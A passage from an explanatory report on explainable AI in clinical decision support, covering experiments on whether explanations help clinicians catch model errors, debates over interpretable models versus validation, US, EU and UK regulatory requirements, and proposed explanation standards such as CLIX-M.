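Explanations can help clinicians catch some errors and miss others, leaving the total unchanged. In a hypothetical set of 20 wrong predictions, 5 have a fault that is visible in the explanation and 15 have a hidden one. Without explanations, clinicians catch 40% of each kind, or 2 visible and 6 hidden faults. With explanations, they catch all 5 visible faults but only 3 hidden ones, because the other 15 explanations look reasonable and clinicians check those patients less carefully. The total is 8 in both cases. A researcher who reported only the total would conclude that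 explanations had no effect, although they raised detection of visible faults from 40% to 100% and lowered detection of hidden faults from 40% to 20%.

Clinicians who look for faults in explanations will also reject some correct predictions. In the Australian study of ward patients, for example, length of stay was often the top feature. A doctor could reasonably find that odd even when the prediction was correct.

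Experiments should therefore plant several kinds of fault and report the results for each separately. The *JAMA* experiment used biased models that relied on absurd reasons, while many of the errors in the antidepressant and simulation studies were visible in the advice itself. None of these experiments planted a mistyped, outdated or misfiled result in a patient's record, although attribution displays are best suited to revealing that kind of fault.

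### Trials in live care

All these experiments used written cases, stored images or a simulation, and results can differ on real wards. Festor and colleagues describe a kidney injury alert that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. An explanation could fail in a similar way if busy staff never opened it.

A live trial would give some clinicians the prediction alone and others the prediction with an explanation. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still lists this comparison as future work. It recommends adding a third group that also sees the model's uncertainty, and recording every time a clinician overrides the advice.

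In such a trial, unlike in a vignette study, researchers can't plant errors, because it would be unethical to do so in the care of real patients. They have to wait for the model to make its own. If 20% of alerts are wrong, collecting 350 wrong ones in each group takes about 1,750 alerts per group, or 3,500 in total.

Deciding which alerts were wrong is also hard, because treatment changes the outcome. If a patient gets prompt care after an alert and stays well, the alert may have been wrong, or the care may have worked. Independent clinicians could review each record as it stood at the time of the alert, without knowing which display the ward had used. They could look for faults such as an outdated lactate value and judge whether the patient needed urgent attention.

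If a trial randomised individual alerts to appear with or without explanations, doctors could learn how the model behaves from the explained alerts and apply that to the unexplained ones, as the online participants who guessed a model's predictions seem to have done. Randomising whole wards would reduce this problem but require more patients, because staff on the same ward tend to behave alike.

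## Deciding whether explanations should be required

There is limited evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors, so the case for requiring them rests largely on argument. Some researchers would rely on thorough testing of the model, some would replace black boxes with models people can read, and others defend explanations as one safeguard among several.

### Relying on validation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods can't tell a clinician whether to trust a single prediction. An explanation shows what influenced the model, but the clinician still has to judge whether that influence was reasonable, and people tend to base that judgment on what they already believe. A heatmap over the correct part of a lung looks reassuring whether the model has found pneumonia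 there or a flaw in the image. The paper would rather have developers test models thoroughly on data from several hospitals. Explanations would remain useful to developers and auditors looking for patterns across many patients.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how treatments become accepted in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood, but doctors use both because the evidence shows that they help. Medical theories have also often been wrong, so London gives more weight to measured reliability than to a convincing account of the mechanism.

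The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, while model validation usually measures how well predictions match the outcomes of past patients. Such validation doesn't show that patients did better because a doctor saw the prediction. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, adds that claims about a model's performance transfer less well between settings than drug trial results do. An accurate model can fail at a hospital that labels its data differently or treats different patients.

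Supporters of validation can answer both points by asking for more validation: trials of care with and without the model, a test on each hospital's own data, and monitoring afterwards. This is a strong reply, but that standard is slow and expensive to meet. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. They also reject the idea that medicine treats everything like a drug. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the user has to know enough about the device to control the ways it can fail.

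Even excellent validation shows a doctor only how the model performs on average. It can't reveal that a particular patient's lactate was high because of a seizure. To catch such a problem in a model with five features, the doctor seems to need only a list of the inputs, with times and sources, and not attributions. With 100 features, the doctor also needs to know which values to check first, and an attribution can help with that.

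### The asthma case

The most famous argument for looking inside a model comes from a 1990s project that Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

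The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to send these patients home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The project chose logistic regression over the more accurate neural network. The researchers could have fixed the problem with asthma, but they worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

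Ordinary validation would probably have missed the problem. Suppose 5% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 10% of the others. A model that predicted a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma would be well calibrated at every hospital that gave them intensive care. Its prediction would become wrong only when doctors acted on it. A trial could have revealed this, but patients might have died as a result.

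The case is therefore good evidence that someone should examine what a model has learned before a hospital uses it, but weaker evidence for giving doctors an explanation of every prediction. The researchers noticed the problem in a readable model of all the patients, not in a chart for one patient, and they needed to know how hospitals treated asthma to recognise it. A single success also can't show how often reviewers miss such patterns.

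### Using interpretable models instead

Caruana and colleagues then built a model that was readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for selected pairs of features. They tested it on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest. It also learned the asthma pattern and a similar one for a history of chest pain. Because each feature has its own term, experts could see these patterns and correct or remove them.

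Rudin (2019) makes the general case against post hoc explanations in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which ones. This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the model.

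A small points score shows what a readable model can offer. For the invented patient, it could work like this:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10 |
| High lactate | +12 |
| Fast breathing | +6 |
| Age over 75 | +2 |
| High lactate and fast breathing together | +6 |
| High lactate and age over 75 together | +4 |
| **Predicted risk** | **40%** |

If the lactate result turns out to be another patient's, and this patient's own lactate is normal, the doctor can subtract 12, 6 and 4 to get 18%. The SHAP chart doesn't allow this calculation because it shows a single 17-point bar for lactate. However, neither the score nor the chart is a guide to treatment.

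Rudin argues that interpretable models, which are usually criticized for predicting less well, often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, as patient records mostly do. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as a conventional clinical score. The sepsis studies don't settle whether interpretable models are less accurate, because they compared machine learning with older severity scores rather than, as would be fair, with an interpretable model trained on the same patients.

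A more serious problem is that some tasks don't suit a short list of features. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible throughout clinical medicine and prefers neural networks with interpretable parts, such as one that compares mammograms with earlier cases. Large hospital record models are also difficult to simplify, and no ward doctor would read a sum of 300 curves, even if it is technically readable. Overlapping features remain a problem too, because two equally accurate points scores could divide the credit among those features differently.

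Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, combine this position with the case for validation. They caution against requiring explanations for black boxes, because developers could currently meet such a rule only with post hoc methods. But they would use an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, where patients are owed a fair procedure. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". Their argument is persuasive for decisions such as who gets the last intensive care bed, because the people who lose out can reasonably ask which rule the hospital applied, but it is less so for an alert that only sends a nurse to check on someone.

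### Explanations as one safeguard among several

Cinà and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but don't think they justify abandoning explanations. Their best argument is that much of the doubt about explaining single predictions comes from images, where a pixel means nothing by itself and a highlighted region doesn't show what the model recognised there. In a patient's record, each feature has a clear meaning. If an explanation picks out body mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible, and can report a suspicious one to the people monitoring the model.

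They also argue that misuse of explanations is a reason to train the people who use them. Researchers often misunderstand p-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, but few people would ban significance tests. They add that a hospital can have both explanation and validation. They say developers discard most models before clinical testing because explanations show that the models are clinically implausible. They cite no data for this, but if it is true, explanations prevent a lot of unnecessary testing.

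Ghassemi and colleagues could accept much of this, because they also see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models. The disagreement is mainly about the chart a doctor sees for one patient. A clear feature name removes one source of confusion, but it can't show that a result is outdated or that the model gives it too much weight. The experiments on SHAP-type explanations and feature lists also found no reliable gain in accuracy. Training might change this, but nobody has shown that it does.

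The safeguard argument also assumes that an extra check can't do much harm, but a reassuring chart can lead a doctor to check the patient less carefully. One member of the team, Cinà, worked at Pacmed, an Amsterdam company that develops AI for hospitals. This connection is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

Cinà and colleagues suggest that guidelines should allow explanation methods without prescribing one, and should ask developers to justify their choice. They don't ask for a mandate because they think the methods may not be mature enough.

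None of the three positions supports a rule that every prediction must come with a LIME or SHAP chart. A more defensible rule would require validation for every model. Developers who want to use a black box would also have to show how much more accurate it is than an interpretable model on the same data. A gain of ten percentage points might justify the loss of readability when a gain of one would not. Developers could choose whether to give clinicians attributions, but they would have to test any they offered.

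### United States: a condition for avoiding device regulation

US law contains a condition that resembles a duty to explain, but its purpose is to decide which software counts as a medical device. Congress changed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
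2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or individual test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

Software that fails the fourth criterion isn't illegal. It is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as one. The agency's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the FDA issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. A SHAP chart would provide only a small part of what the FDA recommends:

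| What the software or its labelling should provide | What a SHAP chart adds |
|---|---|
| The purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | The names of the features |
| A plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results | Nothing |
| Relevant information about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Each feature's contribution, but no warning that a value is missing |

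The FDA comes closest to asking for an attribution in an example of software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor can't learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations", and partly because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or give enough detail about its development and validation data. A list of signed numbers is only one way to identify key variables. In another example, software for kidney failure passes by describing how the patient's information matches the criteria in a treatment guideline.

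No explanation can satisfy the fourth criterion if the decision is urgent, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Its guidance lists as devices sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration. An urgent alert for the invented patient would therefore be a device even with a perfect SHAP display.

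Whether the FDA enforces device requirements can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The agency makes a similar distinction between software that predicts the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant and software that makes predictions from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

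This is more permissive than the 2022 guidance, under which a risk score for a specific disease was normally enough to make software a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for revisions of this size.

The FDA doesn't generally require attributions from software that qualifies as a medical device, either. Babic and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of the AI devices it had cleared or approved used black-box models. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of voluntary guiding principles. The agencies recommend that developers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "When available" allows for devices whose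 logic nobody can describe. The principles focus on what each audience needs and how to present it, and don't prescribe a method of explanation.

### The federal health-record rules

A separate set of US rules, which took effect in 2025, required developers of software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) to give users information about the model as a whole. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified health-record software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments.

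According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, certified software had to support 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. These were facts about a tool, not attributions, and included its purpose, uses to avoid, performance and maintenance. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also lists the criteria for including patients in the training data, how well those patients represent the intended setting, steps taken to ensure fairness, and how the developer validated the tool externally. In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General compared this set of facts, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

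Although a nutrition label couldn't have explained to a ward doctor why the invented patient's risk was 40%, the hospital could have learned from it that the developer had trained the model only on surgical patients, which no SHAP chart would show.

ONC has decided to drop the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in October, and the relevant changes take effect on 28 December 2026. They remove the source attributes, users' right to access and modify them, and the developer's duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. ONC made these changes partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information.

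That is a weak reason for removing it. The people who choose and audit a hospital's software are more likely to read a model's validation history than a doctor responding to an alert, and they need it more. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and market expectations, and advises healthcare providers to review their agreements. Large hospitals may be able to insist on the same disclosures, but small ones have less bargaining power.

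### European Union: output that users can interpret

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Clinical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a deterioration model would normally qualify. Software is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance.

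Articles 13 and 14 apply to both groups. Under Article 13, developers must make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Developers must therefore describe any explanation function a system has, but the article doesn't explicitly require every system to produce an attribution.

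Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions available interpretation tools and methods as something to take into account. LIME and SHAP could be such tools, but a hospital would still have to show that its staff could interpret the output, and a chart that doctors misread would be poor evidence of that.

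Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it covers fewer clinical systems. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A person has this right when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

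A patient given low priority by an emergency triage system might be able to use this right. A ward patient whose deterioration did not trigger an alert could not use it if the alert system was classed as high-risk only because it was a medical device. A SHAP chart would not be enough for the triage patient, because it could show why the model predicted a low risk but not whether the nurse followed the prediction, what else the nurse considered or why the patient had to wait.

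The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. High-risk systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those covered through product law, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

### United Kingdom: principles and work in progress

The UK has no equivalent of Article 13 for clinical AI. The MHRA regulates AI that qualifies as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate LIME and SHAP. Manufacturers must provide the information users need to operate a device safely, taking account of users' training and knowledge, but the regulations don't require an explanation of each output.

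The MHRA's programme for reforming the regulation of medical software includes a strand called Project Glass Box, which is based on the view that existing requirements don't adequately consider how well people can interpret AI. The agency also supports the 2024 transparency principles and has held workshops with clinicians on what explanations could contribute. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. None of these steps creates a legal duty to provide an attribution.

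| Rule | Attribution for each prediction? | General information about the model? | Must users be able to review or interpret the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US independent-review criterion | No, but the FDA expects key variables | Yes | Yes, for software to avoid device regulation |
| 2024 transparency principles (voluntary) | No | Yes, including its logic when available | Encouraged |
| US health-record rules, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes | No |
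| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, an explanation of the decision | The system's role in the decision | Not covered; the right belongs to the affected person |
| UK device regulations | No | Information needed for safe use | No specific duty |

None of these rules mentions LIME or SHAP in its requirements. A developer who advertises a SHAP display as "compliant" is therefore overstating what the display can establish, and a competitor without one hasn't necessarily broken any rule. A hospital that wants a particular kind of explanation has to specify it in the contract, including the baseline, the scale and the evidence that clinicians can interpret it.

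## Writing an explanation standard with clinicians and ML researchers

Because no law prescribes a format, hospitals and developers who want consistent explanations have to agree on a standard themselves. It could cover three things:

| What the standard fixes | Example for the invented patient | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| How to compute the explanation | SHAP values in percentage points, with last year's ward patients as the reference group | Two hospitals show different bars for the same patient and model |
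| How to display it | The baseline and prediction at the two ends, and the time of each result | Clinicians misread a correct calculation |
| What evidence must support it | A comprehension test and an experiment that includes wrong advice | A format spreads because people like it |

Writing an explanation standard requires machine-learning experts for the calculation, clinicians and designers for the display, and people who can run experiments for the evidence. Existing guidelines concentrate on evidence and leave most details of the calculation and display unspecified.

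### The CLIX-M checklist

The closest thing to a standard for clinical explanations is CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, wrote it for people who develop, evaluate or review explanations in clinical decision support systems. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The items fall into four groups:

| Group | What researchers report |
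|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Why they provide explanations |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Relevance to the clinical task; 3. Coherence with clinical reasoning; 4. Actionability |
| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness against a known answer, where one exists; 6. Confidence; 7. Consistency; 8. How they combined several explanation methods, if they did; 9. Whether the method can capture causes |
| Model attributes | 10. Links to the patient's course over time; 11. Bias and fairness; 12. Differences between correct and incorrect predictions; 13. Interpretation of the findings; 14. Limitations |

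Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales:

| | Relevance | Coherence | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Very irrelevant | Very incoherent | Not actionable |
| | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Slightly actionable |
| | Relevant | Coherent | Actionable |
| Highest | Very relevant | Very coherent | Highly actionable |

For the invented patient, a doctor might rate age as very relevant but not actionable. Brankovic and colleagues therefore advise against adding the three scores together, except to get an overall impression of usability. They recommend using several experts and choosing the threshold for each purpose. The checklist's wording still needs work. Its table has researchers assess "actionability" under both relevance and actionability, so two teams could rate different things under item 2.

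Researchers can measure confidence in a global explanation by repeatedly resampling the data (taking 70% each time, for example), recomputing the explanation, and reporting each feature's average rank and contribution with a confidence interval. They can also retrain the model with different samples and random seeds, much as in the earlier retraining check. Both procedures describe global explanations, so a narrow interval for lactate across all patients is little help in judging the uncertainty of one patient's 17-point bar.

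To assess consistency, researchers check how much explanations change with design choices, whether methods pick the same features across all patients, and whether they agree on the sign of each contribution for a given patient. Besides the agreement measures described earlier, the checklist suggests Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If most contributions are positive, two methods might agree on 80% of signs by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

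Researchers could complete all 14 items without stating the SHAP baseline, testing whether clinicians understand the chart, or checking that the chart reflects what the model computes. The "correctness" item doesn't cover that last check, because it compares the explanation with a clinical answer, not the model.

Brankovic and colleagues also advise developers to display only highly relevant, actionable variables. Other variables can remain in the model or appear as optional context. They give the example of length of stay, which is associated with a higher risk of deterioration but is not something clinicians can act on. Ten of the 14 clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* similarly wanted actionable data such as physiological trends.

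This advice keeps displays short, but following it literally can mislead people. Without the bar for age, the invented patient's chart would stop at 36%, although the prediction is 40%. In the Australian deterioration study, length of stay was often the top feature, so hiding it would often make the second most important feature look like the most important. A safer rule is to show every large contribution but give less space to those nobody can act on.

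### How CLIX-M came about

The checklist draws on published research and on a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre, part of the national science agency CSIRO. That study was probably the interviews with 14 intensive care clinicians, which involved many of the same researchers. Two researchers agreed on how to code each transcript, and the team sent the preliminary findings to the participants for comment, eight of whom replied. General practitioners, psychiatrists and emergency doctors may still need different things from an explanation than intensive care clinicians do.

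Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan a Delphi process with universities, companies, regulators and clinical experts. In a Delphi process, experts vote anonymously on proposed items, see a summary of the group's answers, and vote again, usually until opinions settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior professor to sway the others, but the experts can still agree on a display that clinicians misread.

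The EQUATOR Network's online library of reporting guidelines for health research already lists the checklist, under the title *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025). The listing makes the checklist easier to find but isn't evidence that it improves explanations. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

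### Later uses and the risk of rewarding plausibility

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of a checklist. It describes a system that compares rare neuromuscular diseases and supports its statements with citations to medical literature rather than with LIME or SHAP. The developers marked their own work as fully addressing 12 of the checklist's 14 items. They named causal validity and bias as gaps and explained what was missing, which is useful to readers.

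Some of the full marks rest on a generous reading. Consistency, for example, means that identical inputs produce consistent explanations. As evidence, the developers cite a setting that removes most of the language model's randomness, and figures for how closely clinicians and automated judges agreed when scoring the output. That agreement doesn't show that the system would give the same explanation twice.

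*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues, 2026) gives more cause for concern. The researchers trained models to distinguish low from high blood sugar in patients with diabetes at 11 Spanish emergency departments. SHAP and other methods highlighted age, body temperature, kidney failure, platelets and white blood cells. After practising clinicians reviewed the results, the researchers concluded that the patterns reflected real clinical relationships and met CLIX-M's requirement for plausibility.

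The accuracy figures are much less reassuring. The best models were right in 74% of cases with 20 features and 70% with five. Low blood sugar made up 897 of the 1,215 cases in the first dataset (74%) and 985 of the 1,415 in the second (70%), so always predicting "low" would have done as well, and one of the eight models did this. Some models do seem to have learned something, since one version of gradient boosting found 44% of the cases of high blood sugar. But Rotbei and colleagues didn't compare their models with a simple rule, and argued that the models were more credible because their features fit clinical expectations.

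Such a fit can be easy to find. The models linked high white cell counts with low blood sugar, and the paper cites research connecting white cells to the body's response to low blood sugar. But it also cites research connecting high counts to dangerously high blood sugar, so the researchers could have called the opposite pattern plausible too.

Other ways of scoring agreement have the same weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that checked whether explanations included all the evidence clinicians considered significant, without penalising extra items. A list of every feature would get a perfect score on that measure, although the study kept its explanations short.

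Researchers also differ in how much they infer from clinicians' approval. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes ratings from 12 cardiologists as "a strong validation", but adds in a note that they are not prospective clinical validation. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* more appropriately treats ratings from five clinicians as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of benefit.

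A standard can keep coherence ratings if it also requires a removal test for faithfulness. A low coherence rating should prompt the team to investigate the model, as with the asthma pattern, not to hide or replace the explanation.

### The Oxford tiers

Mesinovic and Zhu, of Oxford University, drew on 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 to propose tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What researchers test | Example for a deterioration alert |
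|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Alignment with medical knowledge, and expert review | Doctors judge whether the main features make sense |
| Next | Impact on decisions: accuracy, time and confidence | Doctors assess patients with and without the explanation |
| After that | Fit with the clinical workflow: use and outcomes | Wards record how often staff open the explanation and how patients do |

The tiers put less demanding checks before more demanding ones, and expert approval is only a start. Even the minimum would be a change for many teams, because only a minority of the 97 studies reported validation with clinicians. Abbas and colleagues found that 18 of 62 decision-support studies used physician feedback for validation. In the kidney disease review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, none of the studies that used SHAP, LIME or similar methods had fully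 validated the explanations with clinicians.

The minimum is weak because both parts measure plausibility. The blood sugar models would probably pass, because their features matched the literature and clinicians had reviewed them. There is also no separate tier for comprehension. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* uses a scale that has one, between showing clinicians an explanation and measuring its effect on decisions. Of the 20 imaging studies in that review, 15 didn't mention explanations, three used them only during development and two showed them to users. None tested understanding or the effect on decisions.

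A stronger minimum would add a faithfulness test and a comprehension test, which both cost far less than a trial. In the second tier, higher confidence alone shouldn't count as success.

Developers should also settle a question that Mesinovic and colleagues raised in 2023: could a simpler model perform as well?

### TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and FUTURE-AI

Three broader guidelines are also relevant to explanations. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) lists TRIPOD+AI for reporting prediction models and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation. FUTURE-AI covers healthcare AI from design to monitoring.

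| Guideline | What it includes on explanations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | No dedicated item; researchers describe the model in enough detail for others to evaluate it, and state what expertise users need | How to compute, display or test an explanation |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Researchers describe how users saw the output, how they learned to use the system, and when they departed from its recommendations | Whether the explanation was faithful, understood or useful |
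| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Developers define with users whether they need explanations and what kind, then test correctness and effects on users | The method, its settings and the pass marks |

TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI are reporting guidelines, so researchers can follow them perfectly and still describe a poor explanation. Brankovic and colleagues criticise TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists for not fully covering how to evaluate explanations and use them in practice. FUTURE-AI comes closest to what a hospital needs, because it treats the need for an explanation as an open question and lists over-reliance as a risk to look for. But two hospitals could both follow it and produce SHAP charts with different baselines and scales.

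### Agreeing on a format

A hospital and a developer could fill these gaps in seven steps:

1. Name the user and the decision. "A ward doctor deciding what to check after an alert" is specific enough to test, but "clinicians who want transparency" is not.
2. Draft the format jointly, starting from how clinicians make the decision now.
3. Fix the technical settings, including the method, software version, reference group, scale and treatment of missing values.
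4. Set the pass marks before seeing any results.
5. Test comprehension with people who didn't help to write the format.
6. Test decisions with right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation.
7. Revise the format after deployment, and repeat the tests that a change could affect.

Clinicians often have no part in developing or evaluating explanations. Barki and colleagues cite a review of 69 cancer studies, 83% of which did not involve clinicians in either.

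*Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful model for joint drafting. The researchers held 11 sessions with 20 surgeons and anaesthetists about a tool that predicts nine complications of surgery. Participants heard about a patient and explained how they would assess the risk before they saw the prototype.

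Starting with the decision revealed needs that doctors might not have raised if they had only commented on a screen. They said that "obesity" in a record was little use without the body mass index. They also wanted to know whether a patient could walk around the block or climb stairs, which records seldom show reliably. No attribution can supply that information, but a display can warn that the model lacks it. Doctors may assess risk weeks before planned surgery but have only minutes in an emergency, so one specialty may need two displays. All the participants were doctors at one American hospital, and the sessions collected their opinions but did not test their decisions.

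According to Hekler and Buettner, developers tend to look for new patterns, while clinicians rely on established medical knowledge. An unexpected feature in an explanation could therefore look like a discovery to developers and an error to clinicians. The team should agree in advance to check the data and the model before deciding who is right.

A Delphi vote can settle choices such as which features to group, but some voting rules let one profession pass items alone. If a panel has 20 clinicians and 5 machine-learning researchers, and an item passes with 80% of the votes, the clinicians could approve a technically impossible item without support from a single researcher. Requiring a majority within each group would prevent this. Questions with a measurable answer, such as whether doctors understand the baseline, should be tested instead of put to a vote.

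Pass marks need to allow for chance. If 27 of 30 clinicians answer a question correctly, the score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A hospital that wants good evidence that at least 80% of its clinicians understand the chart would need to test more of them. If 90 of 100 clinicians answer correctly, the interval starts at about 83%.

For wrong advice, the team has to decide how large a fall in caught errors it would tolerate. Suppose clinicians catch 40% of errors without the explanation, and the explanation makes no difference. By a standard calculation, the team would need about 380 judgements of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 10 percentage points. Ruling out a fall of 5 points would take about 1,500 in each group. The testers should be the people named in the first step. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* notes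 that researchers often recruit lay people or simplify the task because testing with experts takes so many resources.

Few hospitals could run an experiment of that size alone, which is a good reason to share a standard. Each hospital would still need to run local checks after deployment. For example, if the average risk on the ward rises from 10% to 12%, the old baseline no longer describes current patients, and updating it will change the bars in the explanation.

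### An illustrative specification

This one-page specification applies the procedure to the invented patient. Every setting and test result in it is invented too.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a ward doctor who receives a deterioration alert decide what to check first; not for choosing treatment |
| Method and version | Interventional SHAP, exact calculation over all eight feature combinations; model 2.1, explanation software 1.4 |
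| Reference group | 1,000 adults treated on this ward in the past year; average predicted risk 10% |
| Scale | Percentage points of predicted risk |
| Features shown | Lactate +17, breathing +9, age +4; values and times for lactate and breathing |
| Stability | No sampling error; lactate ranked first for this patient in 19 of 20 retrained models |
| Wording | "Predicted risk 40%, ward average 10%. High lactate (4.1 at 14:00) accounts for more than half of the difference." |
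| Warnings | "These bars do not show the effect of treatment. If a result is wrong, correct it and run the model again. The model has no information about recent operations." A flag marks any estimated value or any result more than six hours old |
| Comprehension test | 100 clinicians; pass mark: interval entirely above 80%. Reading the bars 97, knowing the comparison 91, not reading a cause 90, recognising a fault 90: passed. Predicting a change 58: failed. After the team added the instruction to run the model again, 90 of 100 new participants answered correctly: passed |
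| Wrong-advice test | 400 judgements per group. Errors caught: 40% without the chart, 41% with it. Interval for the difference: −6 to +8 points; largest acceptable fall: 10 points. Passed |
| Review | After any change to the model, software or reference group, and at least once a year |

The wrong-advice test indicates that the chart is unlikely to make error detection much worse, but provides no good evidence that the chart improves it. The hospital could reasonably display the chart to help doctors decide what to check, but shouldn't advertise it as a way to catch the model's errors.

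For a model with 30 features, the specification would also have to state which overlapping features the display groups together, how it handles small contributions and, for KernelSHAP, how many samples the software takes.

### One format or several

A single format would make training easier and help staff who move between wards. It would also prevent dangerous differences in basic conventions. If red bars meant higher risk on one ward and lower risk on another, a doctor in a hurry who covers both could misread a chart. With a shared format, hospitals could pool their test results, which matters because a useful experiment takes hundreds of judgements.

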